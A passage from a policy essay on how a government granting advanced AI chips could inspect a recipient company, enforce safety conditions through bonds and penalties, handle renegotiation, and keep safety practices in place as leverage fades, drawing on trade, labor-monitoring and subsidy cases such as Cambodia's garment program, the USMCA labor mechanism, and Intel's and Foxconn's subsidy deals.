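The chipmaker knows its product best and can refuse further sales. Nvidia's new head of compliance will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Access to the board helps, but Nvidia still earns money from the customers it inspects. At the December hearing, senators questioned Huang about sales to Megaspeed and an undisclosed relationship with a former executive there. Whatever the inquiries conclude, a grantor shouldn't have to rely on a seller's word that its customer is honest. The grantor can use the seller's location data, provided it also receives that data directly.

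An auditor paid by the company it checks can bring skills that a government lacks, but may not want to lose the client. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census may be accurate, but Megaspeed chose and pays the firm, and outsiders cannot easily check the result.

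An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can fix much of this (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

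The imagined deal could copy this method directly. The company would pay into a fund it doesn't control, the two sides would draw an assessor by lot from the agreed list, and a second assessor would repeat a tenth of the work. Measuring smoke is simpler than judging a model test, so the method would probably work best for chip counts, customer records and security drills.

An international body would look more neutral to the recipient and could inspect several countries under the same rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material, and the International Labour Organization monitored garment factories in Cambodia under a trade deal with the United States. But such bodies depend on governments for money and access, so they have reason to soften a report about a powerful member. No existing body has the staff or legal right to inspect AI data centers, and creating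 one could easily take longer than a four-year deal.

Splitting the checking is probably the most practical arrangement for the imagined deal. The grantor's officials would count the chips, since this reveals few secrets. Randomly chosen assessors would examine customers, security and testing, and send the grantor their findings without the underlying files.

### When the host country objects

A company can invite foreign inspectors only if its own government lets them in. Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account and punishes fraud under its own law. The American check on Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to export or re-export powerful American chips. An American condition that goes further than these laws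 has no force in either country unless the company or the government agrees to it.

Host governments also complain that they get little cooperation in return. Singapore's police say that Supermicro, the American supplier of the servers in their investigation, gave them limited help when they sought information. They have asked American authorities about it repeatedly since July 2025 and report receiving little. A country that gets this response has less reason to open its data centers to American officials.

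Other objections concern spying. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden access or tracking functions. Nvidia denied that they did. A foreign state can't easily tell a feature that reports only a chip's location from one that does more, so the host's own engineers should be able to inspect any tracking feature. The imagined company is even more sensitive, because its government may use the same data center for military or intelligence work.

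Some of these objections have practical answers. The host's officials can accompany every visit and receive the same report as the grantor. The two governments can choose assessors from a third country, agree in advance which rooms they may enter, and forbid any use of the findings except to judge whether the deal is being kept. The company can keep its government's secret work in a separate building with no licensed chips, so that assessors never need to go there.

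If the host still refuses, the grantor needs an agreed response. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a policy for governments that block its checks. After 60 days, the bureau would start adding the uninspected company to a list that restricts its purchases, and after another 60 days it would start moving the company to the Entity List. This puts pressure on the government through a company that may have wanted to cooperate, which is hard on a private firm but fairer when the state owns part of the company. The grantor should get the host government's written consent to inspections before the first batch ships, because the company can't admit inspectors if its government has refused them visas.

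## Penalties, and requests to change the terms

If inspectors find that the imagined data-center company has skipped its safety work, the grantor can keep the company's bond, withhold the remaining chips or agree to easier terms. The company's guess about which the grantor will choose affects whether it complies in the first place.

### When complying pays

Let C be what the company saves by neglecting its duties for a year, and p the chance that the grantor both detects the breach and punishes it. F is the financial penalty, and L is the value to the company of the deliveries still to come. The company has a financial reason to comply when

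C ≤ p × (F + L)

In the imagined deal, C is $60 million. Suppose p is 0.3 and F is a $50 million performance bond. If the grantor withheld a $625 million batch, the company could spend that money on the next-best chips, so it would lose only the difference in value. Suppose that difference is $6,000 a chip, or $150 million a batch. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Point in the deal | L | p × (F + L) with a bond of 50 | p × (F + L) with a bond of 200 |
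|---|---|---|---|
| After the first batch | 450 | 150 | 195 |
| After the second | 300 | 105 | 150 |
| After the third | 150 | 60 | 105 |
| After the fourth | 0 | 15 | 60 |

With the smaller bond, the company clearly does better by complying in the first two years, and does equally well either way in the third. After the fourth batch, it saves $60 million by breaching and expects to lose $15 million, so it can expect to gain $45 million by doing no safety work in the final year. Better inspections alone can't fix this, because even a company that was certain to lose a $50 million bond would gain $10 million by breaching.

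Raising the bond to $200 million makes the expected loss in the final year equal to the saving, which is just enough. If the company could otherwise earn 5 percent on the money, posting the bond costs it $10 million a year, and it will want something in return. The grantor could pay the company the interest, or ask for the extra $150 million only before licensing the fourth batch.

The formula assumes that only a guilty company loses its chips. If inspectors also wrongly punish a complying company with probability q, the formula should use p − q in place of p. With q at 0.1, the expected loss from breaching after the second batch falls from $105 million to $70 million, and after the third from $60 million to $40 million. Punishing companies that comply can therefore weaken the incentive as much as failing to punish those that breach.

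L is also too high if the company may drop its safety work once the chips stop coming. Each lost batch would then save it $60 million, so the real loss would be $90 million, and a breach would be profitable as early as the third year. To prevent this, the agreement should keep the safety duties in force for chips the company already has. A company would value future batches just as low if it saw a 40 percent chance that the grantor would stop deliveries regardless of its conduct. Washington's repeated reversals of its chip export rules make that fear reasonable.

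C can be much larger than the money saved. A company that skips outside testing may release a model a month before its competitors, and a government that owns part of the company may want a secret training run for reasons unrelated to profit. That government could also quietly reimburse the company for a forfeited bond. The chance of punishment varies by duty too, since a missing alarm is easier to detect than a hidden training run, and a dishonest company will breach where the risk is lowest. The grantor should therefore apply the formula to each duty separately and use the results to compare designs, not as a forecast.

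### Fines and blacklists in the arms trade

Most offset agreements carry penalties, but they tend to be small. India's rules have charged sellers 5 percent of whatever they fail to deliver on schedule. If meeting the obligation costs a seller 10 cents per dollar of credit, it is cheaper to pay the fine for a year and deliver later. In 2021 India reportedly fined the missile maker MBDA less than €1 million for falling behind on its share of the Rafale offsets. The year before, India's auditor had complained that the ministry had no effective way to penalize a defaulting seller once the main contract was over. Such a seller, like the imagined company after its fourth batch, has no deliveries left to lose.

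Blacklisting should deter much more because it puts all of a seller's future business at risk, but it also deprives the buyer of a supplier. After the bribery allegations over AgustaWestland helicopters, India restricted dealings with the parent company, Finmeccanica, and dropped a plan to buy torpedoes from one of its subsidiaries. India's new submarines entered service without the modern heavy torpedoes intended for them, and the government lifted the restrictions in 2021. If blacklisting a company over alleged bribery caused India this much difficulty, sellers can safely assume that it won't blacklist them for a minor breach, such as a late training course.

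A government that grants access to chips has an easier choice because it is refusing to sell. Its own armed forces lose nothing, though its chipmaker will object.

### Withdrawing trade preferences

When a government withdraws a trade preference, it mainly hurts exporters and their workers, but their rulers decide whether to comply. This was a problem in both of the European Union's best-known withdrawals of the past 20 years.

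In February 2010 EU governments decided to suspend Sri Lanka's extra tariff cuts because of failings under three UN human rights conventions, including the one against torture. In June they offered a six-month delay in return for progress, but Sri Lanka had not replied by July 1, according to Agence Europe's *Commission will not make proposals for deferring temporary withdrawal of GSP*. The Hindu reported that the offer came with 15 conditions, which Sri Lanka rejected as interference in its internal affairs. Sri Lanka refused to trade its sovereignty for concessions it valued at $150 million. The tariff cuts ended on August 15.

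Sri Lanka's leaders had just won a civil war, and an honest inquiry into how they won it could have hurt them far more than the loss of $150 million in exports, which fell on other people. The garment industry was a major employer of poor workers, and *Garment Industry in Sri Lanka and the Removal of GSP Plus* predicted that withdrawing the tariff cuts would worsen poverty and inequality. Sri Lanka regained the cuts in May 2017, two years after voters replaced the president. Torture continued at that point, and the new government had not repealed the anti-terrorism law that the EU objected to. The EU seems to have rewarded the change of government more than completed reforms.

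The EU was more selective with Cambodia. It opened proceedings in February 2019, after a court dissolved the main opposition party and 5,007 of the party's local councilors lost their posts. Eighteen months later, the EU restored normal tariffs on some clothing, shoes, travel goods and sugar, which made up about a fifth of its imports from Cambodia. It left the rest duty-free, partly to limit the harm to workers.

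Tanaka (2021), in *The European Union's Withdrawal of Trade Preferences for Cambodia*, measured the effect by comparing the clothes and shoes that lost their preference with those that kept it, since the pandemic was disrupting trade in both. Relative to the goods that kept their preference, EU imports of those that lost it rose by 33.6 percent in July 2020, as exporters hurried to beat the deadline, and then fell by 33.6 percent once the tariffs applied. The EU had imported €944 million of the affected goods in 2019, so a lasting fall of that size would cost Cambodia roughly €317 million of exports a year.

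It is much harder to say how many people lost their jobs. The Cambodia Daily's *Cambodia between COVID-19 and EBA withdrawal* cites a forecast of nearly 225,000 job losses in clothing factories and more than 20,000 in footwear, but attributes the layoffs happening at the time to the pandemic.

The tariffs didn't bring back the opposition. In 2023 a Cambodian court sentenced the dissolved party's leader, Kem Sokha, to 27 years for treason, and the authorities kept the main remaining opposition party out of that year's election. According to Kiripost's *EU Says Cambodia Can Apply for GSP+ Trade Benefits After LDC Graduation*, the EU's ambassador has said Cambodia will keep duty-free access until 2032. Its government therefore has little reason to fear losing the rest of that access.

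The United States reviews its African trade preferences every year and removes countries more readily. At the start of 2022 it dropped Guinea and Mali after coups, and Ethiopia over the war in Tigray. Soon after Washington announced the decision on Ethiopia, the American clothing company PVH closed its factory there, although it blamed the worsening conflict. The war ended in a peace agreement in November 2022, but Ethiopia didn't regain its eligibility in 2023.

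Eswatini, then called Swaziland, is a more encouraging case. It lost its American trade preference in 2015 over laws that restricted unions and protests. Washington had named the laws it wanted changed, the government eventually amended them, and the preference returned in 2018. Garment workers lost jobs in the meantime. The demand probably succeeded because it was specific and the king could meet it without giving up power. The rulers of Sri Lanka and Cambodia might have lost office or faced prosecution if they had complied, and no plausible tariff would have outweighed that.

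Negotiators of the imagined deal should consider who inside the recipient would bear the penalty. If the managers who decide whether to test a model receive bonuses for releasing it early, a bond paid by a state treasury may hardly affect them. The agreement could instead require the company to withhold senior managers' bonuses in any year with a serious breach.

### Penalizing one factory at a time

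The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020, allows penalties against individual workplaces. Under its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, anyone can complain to the US government that a Mexican factory, mine or service center is denying its workers the right to choose a union and bargain through it.

American officials have 30 days to review a complaint. If they find it credible, they ask Mexico to investigate, and Mexico has 45 days to do so and seek a remedy. If the two governments can't agree on one, a panel of labor experts can decide the case. Bown and Claussen explain in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* that Washington can pressure the factory as soon as it requests an investigation, by declining to finalize the customs bill on the factory's goods. The goods still cross the border, but American importers don't know what they will eventually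 owe. IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026) reports that Washington took this step in October against a maker of automotive textiles. If a violation continues, the United States can remove the factory's tariff preference or impose penalties, and it can bar the goods of repeat offenders.

An older American trade agreement with Central America had no such procedure. American and Guatemalan unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala wasn't enforcing its labor laws. The case took nine years, and the United States lost because the arbitrators found that the failures hadn't affected trade in the way the agreement required for a violation.

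The newer mechanism has achieved far more. By mid-2025 the two governments had concluded 32 American cases. In nearly two-thirds of them, workers fired for union activity got their jobs back, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025). Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) counts 11 cases in which workers gained a new union or a new or revised contract. At a General Motors plant with 6,500 employees, workers used the mechanism to get a fair vote on their contract, then formed an independent union and won an 8.5 percent raise.

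The number of cases has kept growing under the Trump administration. Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) counts 20 between January 2025 and late October 2026. La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026) puts the total at 52 by November 12, apparently including a few from Canada. Mexico's labor ministry had finished investigating 49 and found no sign of a violation in 14, though it was defending its own record.

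Most Mexican workers have seen no direct benefit. The American government estimated that the mechanism had helped 42,000 people by January 2025, less than 1 percent of Mexico's manufacturing workforce. Fox Rothschild's *Labor Trade Panel Finds First Employer Liable* reports that nearly $6 million had been awarded by September 2024 for more than 36,000 affected workers, or about $165 each. Others may have gained because employers feared a complaint. Some lost out when VU Manufacturing, an auto-parts company already close to bankruptcy, shut its factory after two complaints instead of bargaining with an independent union.

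The procedure can also be slow when a government resists. Miners at the Camino Rojo gold mine complained in June 2024, and the panel ruled for them in March 2026. Mexico disputed the ruling. The US Department of Labor's *US gets 2nd win in front of US-Mexico-Canada Agreement panel* describes armed men visiting workers' homes to make them join the company's preferred union. The company agreed to replace its general manager and admit the independent union, but the Maquila Solidarity Network reports that workers who had received death threats were still in hiding. The United States lost the first panel case, over another mine, in 2024.

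A chip grantor could likewise apply limited pressure early. When an inspector reports a probable breach, the next batch of chips could go to a guarded warehouse in the grantor's country while a panel takes up to 45 days to review the case. The chipmaker would still make its sale, and an innocent company would wait only a few extra weeks for its chips.

The grantor should also define what counts as a first offense. Half of the 32 concluded labor cases ended as "resolved during review", and the agreement doesn't make clear whether such cases count toward the heavier penalties for repeat offenders. In the imagined deal, a company that fixes a fault only after an inspector finds it should still have that fault on its record.

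Enforcement also needs money. Congress set aside $30 million over eight years to monitor labor obligations, and another $180 million to support Mexico's labor reforms. But an AI deal would lack the labor mechanism's best source of information, which is workers who report violations because they hope to get their jobs back or earn more. Data center employees don't earn more when their company tests a model properly, so the grantor would have to create a similar incentive, perhaps by using forfeited bonds to reward people who report violations.

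### Why grantors renegotiate

By the time a breach comes to light, the grantor has often delivered much of what it promised. Refusing the third batch in the imagined deal would not bring back the first 50,000 chips. It would cost a domestic chipmaker a $625 million sale, possibly because the recipient had neglected a halting system that costs $8 million a year. Punishing the recipient would mainly help by making later recipients take their promises more seriously. The official who decides may have changed jobs before that benefit appears, but will hear the chipmaker's objections within the week.

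A government is more tempted to be lenient about a breach when it has already spent money on the deal. If it has put $40 million into a data center, it can extend a deadline quietly, but ending the deal means admitting that the money was badly spent. The prospect of job losses also encourages leniency, because the people who would lose their jobs usually had no part in the breach, and some of them vote in the grantor's country.

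Alliances can also affect whether a penalty is imposed. In 2020 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to begin the procedure for withdrawing the Philippines' tariff cuts over abuses that included killings in its drug war. The Commission kept talking to the Philippine government and never began the procedure. It may have believed that dialogue would achieve more, but the Philippines was also a partner that Europe didn't want to push toward China.

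A recipient that knows all this will discount a drastic threat. After the first batch, canceling the deal would cost the imagined company $500 million, including the $50 million bond. If the company sees only a 10 percent chance of cancellation, its expected loss is $50 million, less than it saves by breaching. Losing 20,000 of the remaining chips would cost it $120 million. If the grantor were 60 percent likely to detect the breach and impose this smaller penalty, the expected loss would be $72 million, enough to make complying worthwhile.

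Penalties are more believable if they apply automatically. The agreement could state that each failed halting drill removes 3,000 chips from the next batch unless a named minister signs a public waiver. The penalty would then take effect without anyone having to decide to enforce it, and the minister would have to defend any waiver.

### How Intel's conditions became shares

The CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion for American chip factories. Besides the ban on expanding in China, Congress barred companies from spending the money on dividends or buying back their own shares. The Commerce Department also required companies that asked for more than $150 million to plan for their workers' child care and to share part of any unexpectedly large profits with the government. The department would pay the money in stages as construction advanced.

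In November 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. The government badly wanted Intel to succeed because it was the only American company that both designed advanced processors and tried to manufacture them at the leading edge. By early 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, but it had postponed its first Ohio factory from 2025 to about 2030. It lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* describes doubts about whether Intel could still meet the terms of its funding.

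In August 2025 President Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive over past business ties to China. Two weeks later the government and the company announced a new deal. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, the government would pay Intel $8.87 billion, made up of the remaining $5.7 billion of the factory award and $3.2 billion from a separate program for secure military chips. In return the government would get up to 433.3 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at an average price of $20.47, when the market price was nearly $25.

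Five days later, the two sides amended the award and removed most of the original conditions. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists the changes. The department dropped the construction milestones, its share of future profits and any workforce rules that the law didn't require. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and received the whole $5.7 billion at once.

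Most of the conditions that survived were in the act itself, including the limits on foreign expansion, dividends and joint research with certain foreign organizations. The government may still be able to reclaim money if Intel breaks them. Officials could agree to drop contract terms they had written, but not requirements set by statute. A grantor that regards a safety duty as essential should therefore try to put it in legislation, although a mistaken duty would then take longer to correct.

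The new deal did create some incentives. If Intel gives up majority control of its contract-manufacturing business within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At a market price of $30, that right would be worth $2.4 billion, at other shareholders' expense. The shares for the military program are held in escrow until Intel receives the matching payments. If it never receives them, for whatever reason, the government keeps half of the remaining shares for nothing. This works much like a performance bond, except that Intel could lose shares because Congress failed to provide the money.

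The change was defensible because withholding money from a company that was losing billions could have stopped the factories the award was meant to support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get shares in return for the money. The investment did well at first, with Intel's share price rising far above $20 in the following months.

But the shares don't replace the promise to build factories that the government originally bought. The government generally has to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, so it can't use them to insist on a factory in Ohio. As a shareholder, it also now gains when Intel cancels an unprofitable factory, even one it wanted for security reasons. Similarly, a grantor that owned a tenth of the imagined company would gain about $6 million from every $60 million of safety work the company skipped.

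The deal also carried risks for Intel, which warned investors that a court or a later government might find all or part of it unauthorized, and that enforcing a contract against the government is inherently uncertain. A recipient that gives up a grant agreement for a political deal may find the deal no more durable than the grant agreement was.

### Foxconn's smaller subsidy

Wisconsin handled a failed promise better. In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn agreed to invest $10 billion in a factory for large display screens and to create 13,000 jobs. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, which it would pay in cash only after Foxconn had hired the workers and spent the money.

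Foxconn missed its first hiring targets and never built the promised factory. In 2020 the state refused to pay, partly because the smaller buildings on the site weren't the project in the contract. The two sides signed a new agreement in April 2021 that let Foxconn earn up to $80 million for investing $672 million and creating 1,454 jobs.

| | 2017 agreement | 2021 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum state credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million |
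| Promised investment | $10 billion | $672 million |
| Promised jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 |
| Credits per job | About $219,000 | About $55,000 |

Foxconn's job commitment fell by 89 percent and its subsidy by 97 percent. The state could insist on the larger cut to the subsidy because it had paid out almost none of the money. Intel's milestones gave the Commerce Department similar leverage, which it gave up when it paid the remaining $5.7 billion early.

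The local governments did worse, because they had borrowed heavily to buy land and build roads and water lines, and some residents had to leave their homes for a factory that never came. Their contract did have one good clause, which required Foxconn to pay property tax from 2023 as though its site were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it had built there. Microsoft later bought much of the unused land for data centers, which helped the area recover, but nobody could have relied on that in 2017.

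### Telling an adjustment from a surrender

A four-year AI deal will need some changes. If better algorithms make the computing threshold obsolete, both sides should want a new one. If every approved tester is busy, the company might reasonably ask for another 60 days, provided it doesn't use the model in the meantime. These changes keep the grantor's protection intact.

A request deserves more suspicion if it would let the company keep all its chips while doing less to prevent the same danger. Suppose the company offers to replace the theft drills with a security committee because the drills disrupt its business. The committee may be useful, but it won't show whether an employee can copy the weights. Timing also matters, because a company that reports a problem three months early is probably trying to solve it, while one that asks for relief the day after failing a drill is probably trying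 to avoid a penalty.

The grantor can write these distinctions into the agreement before anyone needs them.

| Subject | Clause |
|---|---|
| Timing | The company shall request a change at least 90 days before the duty falls due. The duty applies until the grantor approves the change in writing. |
| Reasons | The grantor may relax a duty only if events outside the company's control have made it impossible, or new evidence shows that it no longer reduces the danger. Higher costs and lost sales are not sufficient reasons. |
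| Substitutes | A replacement duty shall address the same danger. An assessor drawn by lot from Annex A shall first confirm that it protects at least as well. |
| Smaller benefit | If the grantor drops a duty without a substitute, it shall cut every remaining batch by that duty's share of the $60 million safety budget. |
| Fixed terms | Neither side may waive inspections, incident reports or the bond. |
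| Approval | An office that did not negotiate the deal shall decide on each request, and shall publish the old wording, the new wording and its reasons within 14 days. |
| Past breaches | A change applies only to future duties. Penalties already due remain due. |

The clause on smaller benefits follows Wisconsin's example. Outside testing makes up $12 million of the $60 million budget, so a company that dropped it would lose a fifth of each remaining batch, or 5,000 chips. The company would save $12 million but give up chips worth $30 million a year to it, so it would ask to drop the duty only if testing had become much harder than expected. After the fourth batch there are no chips left to cut, so the grantor should keep the same fraction of the bond instead.

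These clauses could be too rigid in an emergency. If a fire destroyed part of the data center, the company couldn't wait 90 days to postpone a halting drill. The grantor could allow an immediate suspension of up to 30 days, once a year, if the company reports the event within 72 hours and takes any affected models offline.

The company needs protection too, because grantors also want to change the terms. A new administration might demand a share of revenue before licensing the third batch, or stop deliveries over an unrelated trade dispute. If the grantor withholds chips for more than 90 days without showing a breach, it should return the bond with interest. The company's duties on the chips it already has would continue, but the grantor would pay for the outside testers and assessors until deliveries resumed.

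## Whether safety practices last once leverage fades

The hypothetical data-center company receives its last 25,000 chips at the start of the fourth year, and those chips may still be running in the eighth. A grantor that wants the safety work to last as long as the chips has to plan for several years in which it has very little leverage over the company.

Leverage fades when the grantor has delivered everything it promised, when the recipient finds a substitute, or when the grantor stops caring about the conditions. The last delivery has a known date, and the grantor can usually anticipate a substitute, since a rival chipmaker takes years to build up production. But a grantor can lose interest within weeks of an election, even if the recipient did nothing to cause it.

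In March 2025 the US Labor Department canceled its contracts with Better Work, an international program that inspects and advises garment factories. According to Supply Chain Dive, the department had been the program's only funder in Haiti and Jordan. Sara Park of Better Work told UN News (2025) that the cuts affected those two countries but not the others, because the others had several sources of funding.

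### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how power shifts from a foreign company to the country it invests in, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the first bargain favors the company, but the country can gradually use the company's assets as leverage against it. Suppose a mining company will spend $1 billion on a copper mine only if the country keeps its tax at 10 percent. Once the company has dug the mine, the government can raise the tax to 40 percent. The company will probably stay as long as the mine covers its running costs, because it can't move the mine elsewhere.

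The theory fits mines and oil wells better than factories. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that the bargain does not inherently obsolesce in manufacturing. This is probably because a factory keeps needing new designs, parts and export customers from its parent company. Andersson points out that governments almost stopped nationalizing foreign firms in the 1980s. This seems to contradict Vernon, though perhaps less than it appears, because governments can also take a larger share through taxes and regulations.

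In a chip deal, the grantor is in the mining company's position because it can't recover the chips once they are delivered. Each delivery therefore shifts power to the recipient. The grantor's chipmaker has at least been paid, so the grantor loses influence over the chips rather than money.

The recipient makes commitments too. Suppose the company spends $1.4 billion on a building with power and cooling for one make of chip, and its engineers learn to program that make. If the grantor asks for more before releasing the third batch, the company can't easily leave the deal. It gains the stronger bargaining position only after the fourth delivery, and only temporarily. In this respect, a chip deal resembles manufacturing more than mining, because a mine can produce copper for decades, while AI chips are usually out of date in about five years and the company then has to find more.

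### Cambodia's garment factories

The best evidence on what happens when an incentive disappears comes from Cambodia. From 2000 to 2004, the United States let it export more clothing in return for better factory conditions. The incentive ended because rich countries had agreed to abolish garment quotas worldwide, not because of anything Cambodian factories had done. This makes it easier to see how factories behave without the incentive, although no similar country kept its quotas for comparison.

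*Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski, 2005) describes the design of the 1999 agreement between the United States and Cambodia. Polaski was the State Department's senior official for international labor affairs until 2002, so this is partly an insider's account. The agreement limited Cambodia's twelve largest categories of clothing exports, which had not faced quotas before. It offered to raise the limits each year if the factories substantially complied with Cambodian labor law and international labor rights. Officials from the two countries met twice a year to set goals for the next six months. The United States raised the quotas by 9 percent for each of the first three years, 12 percent for 2003 and 18 percent for 2004.

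Cambodia's own inspectors couldn't supply the evidence for these decisions. Civil servants earned about $28 a month, while the minimum wage in a garment factory was $45, and inspectors often took bribes. The two governments turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that had never inspected private workplaces. It hired eight local monitors and gave them a 156-item checklist. The ILO published only combined results after the first round of visits, but after a second visit it named each factory and listed what the factory had failed to fix.

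Monitoring was voluntary for factories at first, but the quota bonus went to the whole country, so a factory could stay out, spend nothing and still share in the larger quota. In 2001 the Cambodian government ended this by giving export quota only to factories that accepted monitoring.

Most factories improved, though few fixed everything. Of those the ILO had reinspected when Polaski wrote, 61 percent had made between a third and two-thirds of the suggested corrections, and 8 percent had made more. About a third had done nothing about excessive working hours. The quota bonus added about $56 million of exports in 2002, while monitoring cost less than $700,000 a year.

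### What happened after the quotas ended

Cambodia's government and manufacturers asked the ILO to stay on in 2003 because they believed foreign clothing brands would pay for verified working conditions. Factories still had to accept inspections to export, and most kept the improvements they had made.

Brown, Dehejia and Robertson (2012), in *Retrogression in working conditions*, examined 2,113 visits to 446 factories between 2001 and 2011. From one visit to the next, factories went from passing to failing on an item in only 3.5 percent of cases. It was even rarer for a factory to fix a fault and then let it return. Reversals did not become more common during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, when orders fell and managers had strong reasons to cut costs.

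Small lapses can add up, though. The visits were about ten months apart, so if 3.5 percent of good practices lapsed between visits and factories restored none, about a sixth would be gone after roughly four years, the length of the imagined chip deal. Average compliance in Cambodia still rose until about 2010 because factories fixed more practices than they let lapse. They might not have kept up with the lapses if the monitors had stopped coming.

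This evidence also has gaps. The ILO made no full inspections in 2003 and 2004, when the bonuses were largest, and didn't resume them until December 2005, so the data would miss a brief slump just after the quotas ended. Robertson (2020), in *Pioneering a New Approach to Improving Working Conditions in Developing Countries*, adds that special limits on Chinese and Vietnamese clothing lasted until 2007 and 2008, which may have protected Cambodia from its toughest competitors.

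Critics of the program gave a much bleaker account. The Stanford International Human Rights and Conflict Resolution Clinic's *Monitoring in the Dark* (2013), written with the Worker Rights Consortium, found that garment workers' real wages and job security had fallen during the program's eleven years. Employers had moved nearly all workers onto temporary contracts and used the threat of non-renewal to discourage unions. Much work also went to subcontractors monitors never visited.

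Both accounts can be right, because a monitor can confirm that a factory pays the legal wage while inflation reduces what the wage buys. The practices on the checklist mostly survived, and the losses were mainly in things it didn't cover. The imagined company could likewise keep running every drill its contract requires while moving its riskiest research to a building without licensed chips.

### When the naming stopped and started again

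Under pressure from factories, the ILO program stopped naming violators in November 2006. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, by Ang, Brown and colleagues, compares inspections before and after the change. While the program named violators, average compliance rose from 82.5 percent at the first visit to 84.8 percent at the second. Afterward, it barely changed between the two visits, from 88.3 to 88.4 percent. Factories whose main buyer had no public policy on social responsibility became slightly less compliant, but stayed above their starting level.

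Factories that joined later also started from a higher level and had less to fix, which may explain part of the slowdown. Brown and colleagues also found that reversals were more common while the program was naming factories, possibly because most visits in that period were a factory's first or second, when conditions change most in both directions. Disclosure probably did more to make factories improve than to stop them from slipping back.

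The program resumed publishing results for individual factories in March 2014. It posted online every factory's record on 21 critical issues, such as whether emergency exits were unlocked, and gave special attention to the worst performers. By the program's own figures, the share of factories complying on the critical issues rose from 30 to 46 percent. Robertson (2019), in *Lights On*, found that compliance on these issues improved relative to everything else the monitors checked.

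Average compliance on all issues was falling at the time, so some factories may just have shifted their effort to what the public could see. But *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* analyzed 5,330 Better Work assessments from several countries from 2015 to 2020 and found that disclosure also improved standards whose results stayed private. The effect was stronger where local media paid attention.

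Publicity didn't improve compliance at the worst factories, which fell further behind. Many of them were small and resembled factories that had already closed. Shaming works best on a company that has a reputation to protect and can afford to improve.

Some observers think the program never recovered from losing the quotas. In texfash's *Global Compliance Shifts Challenge Cambodia’s Garment Industry on Climate, Labour, Governance*, the researcher Andrew Crawford says it has lost some relevance because it no longer has real economic incentives behind it. The evidence broadly supports this. Factories kept most of the improvements they had already made, but after the quotas ended the program had much less power to make them do more.

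### Reforms before a trade deal

Governments often reform before they sign a trade agreement, when they still have something to gain. *Greening up* (Postnikov and Bastiaens, 2017) argues that the fines and sanctions in American agreements lead partner countries to raise environmental standards during the negotiations. European agreements rely more on dialogue, so their effect tends to come later. Both kinds usually forbid governments to lower existing environmental standards to gain trade, which helps lock in earlier reforms.

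Kim similarly argues that governments hoping for a deal with a rich country tighten their labor laws beforehand to look like suitable partners, and tested this on American trade partners from 1982 to 2005. Such studies may overstate the effect of a trade deal, because governments already planning to reform may also be keener on one.

Peru's experience shows why a reform required by a trade agreement may still need protection after the signing. Its agreement with the United States required an independent agency to inspect logging. In December 2018, almost ten years after the agreement took effect, Peru put the agency under its environment ministry. The United States requested formal consultations within weeks, and Peru reversed the decision in April 2019. The agency regained its independence because the United States was still paying attention and could still invoke the agreement.

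### Conduct after joining the European Union

Countries must adopt the European Union's entire body of law before they join. The EU has no procedure for expelling members, so one might expect countries to comply less with that law after joining. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004, and researchers soon disagreed about whether their compliance had declined.

*After Conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) compared how often EU members broke EU law and how quickly they settled the cases. In their first four years, the new members did better than almost all the older ones. *Why No Backsliding?* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches 2010) found that reform slowed after accession but that the new members had generally not gone backward. These countries had spent years building offices to turn European rules into national law, and the offices kept working after the countries joined.

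*Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2008) examined how the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia applied labor laws that the EU required. All four had passed the laws, but their courts and inspectors were often too weak to enforce them, so some of the laws had little effect in practice. Such weak enforcement can easily go unnoticed in a count of legal cases in Brussels.

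Some countries later backslid more than the early studies suggested they would. Hungary and Poland had both met the EU's democratic conditions for entry, but Hungary's government from 2010 and Poland's from 2015 weakened the independence of their courts. The EU eventually used its payments to members as new leverage, suspending €6.3 billion of funding for Hungary in December 2022.

Technical rules, such as those on food labels or factory emissions, seem to last fairly well because officials and companies organize their work around them. Rules that restrain a country's leaders are more fragile because the leaders have the motive and the power to remove them. For the imagined company, access controls on model weights resemble the technical rules. A ban on secret training runs is much more likely to fail because it would restrain the government that partly owns the company.

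### How long chip leverage can last

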